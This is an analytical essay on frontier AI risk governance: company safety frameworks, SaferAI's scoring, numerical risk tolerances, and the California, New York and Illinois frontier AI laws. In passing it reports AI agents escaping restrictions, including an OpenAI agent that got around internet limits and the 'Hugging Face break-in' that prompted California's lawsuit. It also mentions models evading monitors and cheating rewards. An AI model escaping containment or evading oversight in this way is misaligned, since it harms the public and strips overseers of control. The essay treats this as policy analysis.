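Evidence can also be narrower than it first appears. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update*, a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, the company clarified that its red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

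### Following one finding for Claude Opus 5.5

Readers can follow Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological weapons for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, in the company's summary of the system card. Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and since version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches it only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, since a model could greatly assist an expert team without replacing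 the best specialists.

Anthropic ran its tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. It found Opus 5.5 about as capable as earlier models that it had treated as CB-1 out of caution, so it treated Opus 5.5 the same way. It did not claim to have proved that the model can give enough help to meet the CB-1 threshold. In the summary for Mythos 5.1, it admitted that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold.

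On novel weapons, Opus 5.5 scored about the same as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Anthropic also relied on red-teaming by experts, who examined the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold and found no improvement. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on the abstracts of papers, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human experts and therefore did not cross CB-2.

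The safeguards go somewhat further than these findings might suggest. Opus 5.5 has the protections that Anthropic attaches to CB-1, including real-time classifiers. It also has broader limits on biology research that could help or harm, even though Anthropic had placed it below CB-2. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5.5 has only the CB-1 protections.

The last step, the residual risk, is harder to trace. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that the catastrophic risk from known weapons is "low but not negligible" with the safeguards in place. Its summary for Opus 5.5 gives no such rating. A reader might reasonably infer that the same rating applies, because Anthropic considers the two models similar in this field and protects them in related ways.

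Anthropic makes this kind of inference itself. It placed Sonnet 5.5 below the higher weapons threshold because Opus 5.5, a more capable model, was below it, and it used similar reasoning for Haiku 5.5. This saves a lot of expert time and is sensible as long as the experts judged the strongest model correctly. If they were wrong about Opus 5.5, the case for the models Anthropic compared with it would also be weaker.

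### OpenAI's plan for safety cases before training

A release decision comes too late to prevent harm during training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The week before, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

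OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

Under the guidelines, the training team would document how it had checked the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and how it would contain and monitor the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the controls in more detail. Someone from another team would write a dissent to identify weaknesses in the safety case and give a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to answer it. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, training would pause automatically. Staff would also have to be ready to pause every affected run if they discovered something that invalidated the safety case, such as a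 new security flaw.

These are concrete improvements on a general promise to train safely, and an auditor could check several of them from records. thezvi considers the full list far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that listing the remaining risks one by one does little to address risks nobody has thought of. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because repeated attempts would be a warning about the model even if the safeguard blocked them all.

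By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases.

### Who makes the release decision

Even with good evidence, someone must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to assign responsibility for managing such risks, but each company arranges this differently.

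OpenAI's staff prepare two reports under its Preparedness Framework. The Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report describes how the company designed its safeguards and checked that they work. According to OpenAI in 2025, the Safety Advisory Group uses both reports to assess the residual risk, then advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

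The September guidelines would give more people a veto, at least over training runs. According to 卜, a senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have one. All three are senior managers, and thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the power isn't concentrated at one level.

Their independence also depends on whom they report to. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, argued this would bring safety staff into important decisions earlier. He may be right, but the change also puts one executive in charge of both the people building the models and the people who might want to stop them.

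The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust involved in high-risk cases. The teams behind the Risk Reports now prepare much of the evidence. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team could object publicly to the 2025 pilot because the company published the team's review. METR could also object publicly from outside the company, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February section did not adequately support its conclusion. A published objection doesn't block a release, but it lets outsiders see that the evidence is in dispute.

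Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies more on committees. When a model reaches an alert threshold, company bodies review and approve the response plan. The framework's examples of these bodies are the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It does not specify which of them would make the final decision in a particular case.

Employees without a formal veto have to persuade someone who has one. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives ignored them to meet release deadlines, Frenkel and colleagues report. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, later resigned and wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch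 to the next", according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so with GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, after its researchers raised concerns in internal testing.

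## How the published frameworks compare with risk-management standards

Standards bodies have written down much of what makers of aircraft, reactors and medical devices have learned about managing dangerous products. Outsiders can compare an AI company's framework with these standards, which the company did not write. The standards don't fit AI perfectly, because most of them are older than today's general-purpose models.

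### What an established standard requires

Take a company that makes insulin pumps. Before it tests a new pump, it decides what chance of a fatal overdose it can accept. It lists the ways the pump might cause one, such as a software fault or a nurse typing the wrong dose, and estimates how likely each is. If the total is above the limit, it redesigns the pump and recalculates the risk. Once the pump is on sale, the company collects fault reports and checks them against its estimates. Senior managers are responsible for this process, and a separate body, such as the board, checks that they carry it out.

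This is roughly the process in *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote these guidelines for any organisation and any kind of risk. They define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers a missed sales target as well as a death. Safety standards define risk more narrowly. ISO 14971, for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether an AI model is safe.

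Two documents from 2023 deal with AI specifically. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation that makes or uses AI runs its processes as a whole, including risk management. Its objectives include accountability, transparency and having enough staff who understand AI. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations that follow it record why they are building a system, whom it could affect and in what setting, then measure the risks and keep both the record and the measurements up to date. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which puts more weight on testing models, bringing in outside assessors and monitoring after release.

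All three are standards for a management process, so a company meets them by having suitable procedures, following them and keeping records. A standard for a technical result instead sets a value that the product must reach, whatever procedure the company used. For example, under a US aviation standard, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

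Frontier AI has process standards that only partly fit it and no agreed technical limits, such as how often a misuse filter may fail or how much help with a weapon is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that existing AI standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, and that high-quality, widely adopted tests are in short supply. A company could have an excellent management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a model that helps people make pathogens.

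### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025; revised March 2026) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal that adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

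The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Within each dimension, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it considered more important. Companies could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. For example, one criterion is whether the company describes the most risk it will accept in each domain. Meta got 75% for listing specific catastrophes it must prevent. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

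One researcher gave the initial scores for three dimensions, and a second scored governance. Two more then checked that the first two had scored the companies consistently. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

| Dimension | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% (Cohere, Microsoft, Naver) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
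| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% (Cohere) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% (xAI) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% (Cohere) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

For the last column, SaferAI added up the highest score any company had earned on each criterion. A company that adopted the best existing commitment for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

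Governance has the most room for easy improvement. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, and some AI companies have adopted one or another of these, so the combined score reaches 75%. But the median score for having an executive risk officer is zero, and seven of the twelve frameworks contain nothing on internal audit. The combined score for risk analysis is only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can't borrow good methods here because some don't exist yet.

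Every company scored poorly on a few basics. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed, although OpenAI's first framework had included a workstream for this. The median score for measures against loss of control, where a model escapes its operators' direction, was 6%. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on its filters.

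Anthropic's score of 34% means that its document contains about a third of what SaferAI wanted to see, weighted by how important SaferAI considers each item, not that Anthropic has dealt with a third of the risk. SaferAI gave credit for a threshold even if the company had set it far too high, and it didn't examine what companies do in practice. Sixteen of the 65 top scores went to companies outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers. Those companies may have good ideas to copy, or they may find ambitious promises easier to write because they face less pressure to carry them out.

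The ranking also depends on what the raters count. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause, which would probably lower Anthropic's score, but the new Risk Reports might partly offset that.

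### Where frameworks and standards agree and differ

*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford research memo (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000 and several related standards, but does not score them. Some SaferAI staff co-wrote the memo, so its agreement with the SaferAI study is not independent confirmation.

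The frameworks and the standards share a broad outline, in which a company assigns responsibility for risk, assesses the risk against criteria set beforehand, chooses measures to reduce it, and periodically updates these arrangements. The most important difference is in the criteria. Under the standards, a company judges a risk by how likely and how severe the harm would be, while the frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do.

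Capability is only one part of risk. A model whose test scores stay the same becomes more dangerous if more criminals use it, and less dangerous if their targets improve their defences. Yet ten of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 10% or less on monitoring such outside changes. The memo also points out that readers can't tell whether thresholds in different domains represent similar levels of risk. OpenAI uses the label High for both biology and cybersecurity, but a High model in one might be many times more dangerous than a High model in the other.

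Under the standards, a company should also search widely for risks and record the limits of what it knows. Most frameworks instead start from a fixed list of risks. A short list lets a company concentrate on the worst dangers, but it is a poor way to discover new ones. To analyse the listed risks, companies rely heavily on model evaluations, whereas the standards recommend combining several methods. According to the memo, companies also rarely explain how they turn test results into an estimate of likelihood or severity.

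The frameworks are also weak on responsibility for managing risk. ISO 31000 makes top management accountable for managing risk and a separate oversight body accountable for supervising it, and it asks both to ensure that this work has enough resources. Most frameworks are vague about resources, and they divide the roles in different ways. Revisions can also make the roles less clear. Google DeepMind's framework once gave three councils as examples of the bodies that would review its response plans. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

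In other respects the frameworks go further than the standards. Anthropic and Microsoft use quick initial tests to decide when a model needs a deeper examination, a practice that general standards rarely mention. Some frameworks provide for outside stress tests and channels for reporting serious incidents. They also include safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release, that the main ISO guidance on AI risk lacks. The standards usually start from a product's intended use, which makes sense for an insulin pump but gives little guidance for a model with many different uses, from writing poems to writing computer viruses.

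Safety standards also rank protective measures, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last. A filter on a dangerous model is a guard, which can fail. The closest thing to a safe design would be a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Open Problems* (Ziosi et al.) reports that filtering training data shows some promise for complex scientific knowledge, but less for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

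The Oxford memo recommends combining the standards' structure with the frameworks' AI-specific measures. That seems sensible, but it would leave the hardest problem unsolved. The standards require a link between test results and actual harm, and the frameworks include tests, but neither contains a reliable method for establishing that link.

### What a numerical risk limit would involve

A *risk tolerance* is the most risk that an organisation will accept. In its strictest form, it combines a probability with a severity, and none of the twelve companies has published one in that form. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

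Here is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. Suppose criminals make 100 ransomware attacks a year on small businesses. One percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. Then a new AI model helps the attackers write more convincing emails and better malicious code, and their success rate rises to 3%. The added expected loss is:

100 × (0.03 − 0.01) × $1,000,000 = $2,000,000 a year

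The developer introduces safeguards that block 95% of this added harm. The remaining 5%, or $100,000 a year, is the residual risk. If the tolerance is $10,000 a year, the safeguards aren't good enough. Only 0.5% of the added harm may remain, so they have to block 99.5%.

With a calculation like this, an outsider can check whether safeguards are "sufficient" and see which assumption to challenge. But every input is uncertain.

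The number of attacks is uncertain because victims don't report every attack, and attackers may make more attempts once AI saves them time. If the number doubled to 200 and the success rate rose to 3%, the added loss would be $5 million, and the safeguards would have to block 99.8%.

Tests show what a model can do in a laboratory, but the calculation depends on how much more often real criminals succeed with the model than without it. Few evaluations involve representative numbers of human participants. If the success rate rose only to 1.5%, 100 attacks would add $500,000 in losses, and safeguards would need to block 98% of that harm. They could let through ten times the share of harm allowed in the previous case.

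Expected loss doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent smaller losses. A one-in-500 chance each year of losing $1 billion has the same expected annual loss as two ordinary ransomware attacks a year that together cost $2 million, but few people would regard the risks as the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore defines thresholds by likelihood and severity together. A regulator could then tolerate small losses fairly often but allow only a very low probability of enormous ones.

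Evaluators would need 600 independent attempts without a failure, by the shortcut described earlier, to show that a filter lets through less than 0.5% of harmful requests. This result wouldn't prove that the filter stops 99.5% of the harm, because attackers can keep trying or switch to another company's model.

Ransomware is one of the easier risks to estimate because there have been many attacks to learn from. There is very little history from which to estimate the yearly rate of biological attacks by amateurs using AI, and there is no relevant record of past catastrophes from loss of control. Other harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a number.

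Researchers are trying to fill some of these gaps. *Open Problems* describes a method by Murray and colleagues that breaks a typical attack into steps, estimates how each step would go without AI, and uses test scores to estimate how much AI changes that. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, but its results still depend on how well the test scores represent what attackers can do.

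### The dispute over numerical limits

People who want numerical limits point to aviation and nuclear power. The aviation limit is equivalent to about one catastrophic failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, they expect operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Public authorities set these limits, whereas AI companies choose their own thresholds.

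Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards. Outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when the company relaxes it. Several frameworks make this worse by limiting the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or the company's previous one. If every new model could be 10% riskier than the last, the risk would nearly double in seven releases, though no single release would look alarming. European transport regulators also use a relative rule, but theirs doesn't allow risk to increase gradually, because a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

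The main counterargument is that numbers would give a false sense of precision. Aircraft engineers don't need to fly a new design for 114,000 years because they can calculate its risk from the failure rates of individual parts. AI developers have no comparable failure rates, and they also face adversaries who change tactics. A company that announced a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone being able to tell. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000 itself warns that quantitative scores can mislead when people use them badly.

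Early standards could also lock in bad practice. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic revised its policy three times between late February and the end of May 2026. A 2024 standard that relied on capture-the-flag scores would by now do little to distinguish between the strongest models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also raised the concern that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

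The worry about early standards is convincing for particular tests but much less so for tolerances, because a limit on deaths or financial losses doesn't become obsolete when a better model appears. The aviation figure comes from a 1988 circular by the US Federal Aviation Administration, and it has outlasted many aircraft designs because it doesn't specify how to build a plane. A regulator could likewise set the amount of acceptable harm and let the tests change.

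A stronger objection is that numerical estimates would be falsely precise, especially for rare catastrophes, where a single number would mostly be a guess. But a company can publish a range and explain its assumptions, as in the ransomware example, and readers would still learn more from that than from a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

Companies could set limits on their safeguards' failure rates sooner, because they already measure those rates. Anthropic publishes the success rates of attacks on its models and could promise not to release a model whose rate exceeds a certain limit. Auditors could check that promise, though they would also have to check that the company hadn't chosen an easy test. Justifying the limit would be harder, because deciding which rate is low enough still requires an estimate of the harm. A 1% failure rate may be fine for a spam filter but far too high for a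 filter that blocks help with biological weapons.

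## How California, New York and Illinois give company frameworks legal force

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Legislators rely on these frameworks and have not set a maximum failure rate for misuse filters or an acceptable yearly risk of catastrophe.

### Who has to comply

Under SB 53 (full text on GovBuddy), a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If the company and its affiliates together also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers need a safety framework.

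A hospital that runs an appointment assistant on one of OpenAI's models has no duties under these laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's almost identical definition excludes companies that only use or license other developers' models or build applications on them.

The revenue test has a less sensible effect because it uses the previous year's sales and ignores money from investors. Suppose an independent laboratory has raised $5 billion and trained a very powerful model but has nothing to sell yet. It is a frontier developer with fairly light duties. If it starts selling in 2027 and takes in $2 billion that year, it doesn't need a framework until 2028.

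California can't correct such gaps quickly. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they would take effect only if the legislature passed them. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company meets the definition. That would be difficult now because the developer knows best how much computing it used.

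The law also covers only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

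Because the harm has to come from a single incident, a model could do a great deal of damage without meeting the definition. If it carried out 100 unrelated cyberattacks that cost $50 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but none would come close to the limit.

### What the company has to publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
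- setting capability thresholds and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards when the tests call for them;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry all this out;
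- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its monitors.

The word "approaches" gives companies a lot of discretion. A developer that never used outside evaluators could probably address the fifth subject by saying so. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had the same weakness.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Much of it is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outsiders were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, so the law gives legal status to a document that companies were already publishing.

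Under this law, releasing a model means making it available to a third party. A company that uses a model only internally therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain them through a records request.

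This arrangement gives officials information they wouldn't otherwise get, but only in a summary of the company's own assessment. The rule also doesn't require the company to make an assessment, so that obligation has to come from the framework.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction is meant to protect. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

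### Changing a promise, and breaking one

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. Within 30 days of a material change, the developer must publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change or the justification.

A company could raise a capability threshold on 1 March, release a model on 5 March that would have crossed the old threshold, and still meet the 30-day deadline by publishing the new framework on 31 March. The legislature didn't specify which version applies before publication, so the Attorney General might argue that the published version still bound the company when it released the model. The company could easily avoid this dispute by publishing the change before releasing the model.

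The rule against false statements is harder to avoid. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

For example, a company might announce that it monitors all internal use of its newest model even though the monitor has been off for a third of that use. If executives knew about the gap, they could hardly claim good faith. If nobody knew, the case would depend on whether the company had checked its monitoring well enough to make the statement reasonable. Internal records would be essential evidence on both questions.

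The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, depending on severity. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to the watchdog writer Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and at that rate the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

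The total could be larger, because the law contains no rule for counting violations. A court might treat six months of inadequate monitoring as one violation or as many. Unless courts find a very large number of violations, the fine is too small to change a decision about a major release. A company probably has more to fear from a lawsuit that exposes its internal records.

### What New York and Illinois changed

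New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version, negotiated with legislators, in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with a version much closer to California's SB 53. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says uses the same core template.

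All three states define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in essentially the same way. They differ mainly in how much detail companies must give and how much power officials have.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
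| Framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Timing of those summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the agency agrees to |
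| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every year |
| Power to add duties by regulation | None for frameworks | Yes, including extra reporting | None stated |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
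| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York's words "in detail" may affect frameworks used outside the state. A developer that operates in all three states will probably prefer to write one framework, and New York's stricter wording would then determine how much it contains. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the new office write regulations and consider extra publication requirements, so regulators can respond to a vague framework without waiting for another vote. They still have no clear power to reject a threshold for being too high, since a company can describe a lax threshold in detail.

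New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which names their main owners and contacts for officials. They must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, so the main benefit of registration is that officials know which companies they supervise and have money to do it.

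The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require large developers to write and follow a framework until 2028, but its requirement for transparency reports has no such delay. In 2027, a company may therefore have to report how it followed a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though most will already have one because of California and New York. The act also calls for risk summaries in machine-readable form, which should help outsiders compare companies. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, beginning in 2028.

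### One policy for the law and another for the public

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate document for legal compliance. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI's compliance document is its Frontier Governance Framework, which it has alongside its better-known Preparedness Framework.

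Gallagher, drawing on monitoring by the watchdog group The Midas Project, argues that Anthropic has put its detailed promises where the law can't enforce them. By this account, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it requires so little. Gallagher says Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with, though the evidence for that motive is the document's content and timing.

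The distinction between a voluntary policy and a legal framework became important in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The promise was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could remove it without following SB 53's procedure for changing a legal framework. That procedure would have required Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days, though it wouldn't have prevented the change. Anthropic chose to explain the change publicly anyway.

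In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. If the legal document repeats or refers to this promise, breaking it could lead to a penalty for failing to follow that document. If the promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the Attorney General would need another legal basis to enforce it.

A company can have good reasons for separate documents, because the law and the voluntary policies cover different harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts far above SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. SB 53 also covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which aren't among the risk domains in Anthropic's current policy. Neither company could therefore be confident that its voluntary policy alone satisfied the law.

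That explains why the companies had to write something new, but they could have added a chapter to the existing policy. Legal exposure better explains why they kept the documents separate. Anthropic once missed a testing deadline by three days. If that deadline had been in a framework under SB 53, the delay would have been a violation, although probably a minor one. A company that expects to experiment and revise its methods has good reason to keep its most ambitious promises out of the legal document.

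This is a weakness in the law as much as in the companies' conduct. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its promises but hardly at all for making weak ones, so a company takes on legal risk with each specific commitment and almost none with a vague one.

Competition adds to the problem. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting them could force a slowdown while competitors kept building. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both were explaining why Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy, but their argument also supports a legal minimum for every company, which SB 53 doesn't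 set for thresholds or safeguards.

The law can still apply to the voluntary policies in some cases. If Anthropic claimed to have followed its Responsible Scaling Policy when it hadn't, that could be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, regardless of which document contained the promise. The Attorney General might also argue that the policy is itself a "frontier AI framework", which SB 53 defines broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A court might not accept this argument when the company has named another document as its framework.

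### Whether trust comes with enough verification

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve others, defends SB 53 partly because it provides evidence for later laws. Legislators can compare what different developers test for and see which disclosures are useless.

Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no express power to inspect a company's records or test a model. Verification therefore depends largely on employees coming forward under the law's whistleblower protections and on the Attorney General's willingness to investigate. A false but internally consistent account could go unnoticed for a long time.

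The Carnegie writers acknowledge that more is needed. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also think officials' early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be, will shape the system for years. New York's legislators have already chosen to require detailed frameworks.

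Three contributors to the report have since taken jobs that give them a closer interest in these choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of the writers, joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which helps carry out SB 53. According to the report, all three had finished their work on it before these moves.

Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write technical standards but objects to leaving them to the companies. One alternative is the American accounting system, in which a specialist nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for company accounts and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. A company's accountants can argue about how to apply a rule, but the company doesn't write the rules its auditor uses. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns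 Hopkins University, and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government chooses the outcomes and competing licensed bodies work out how to achieve them.

Accountants had long experience of bookkeeping and business failures, while AI safety researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the risks. An independent body would face the same scientific gaps as the companies, but it would have less reason to resolve every doubt in favour of a release.

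### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. It was the first suit by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The title page of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

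Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of deception because, according to the complaint, it assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that its agents had escaped. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

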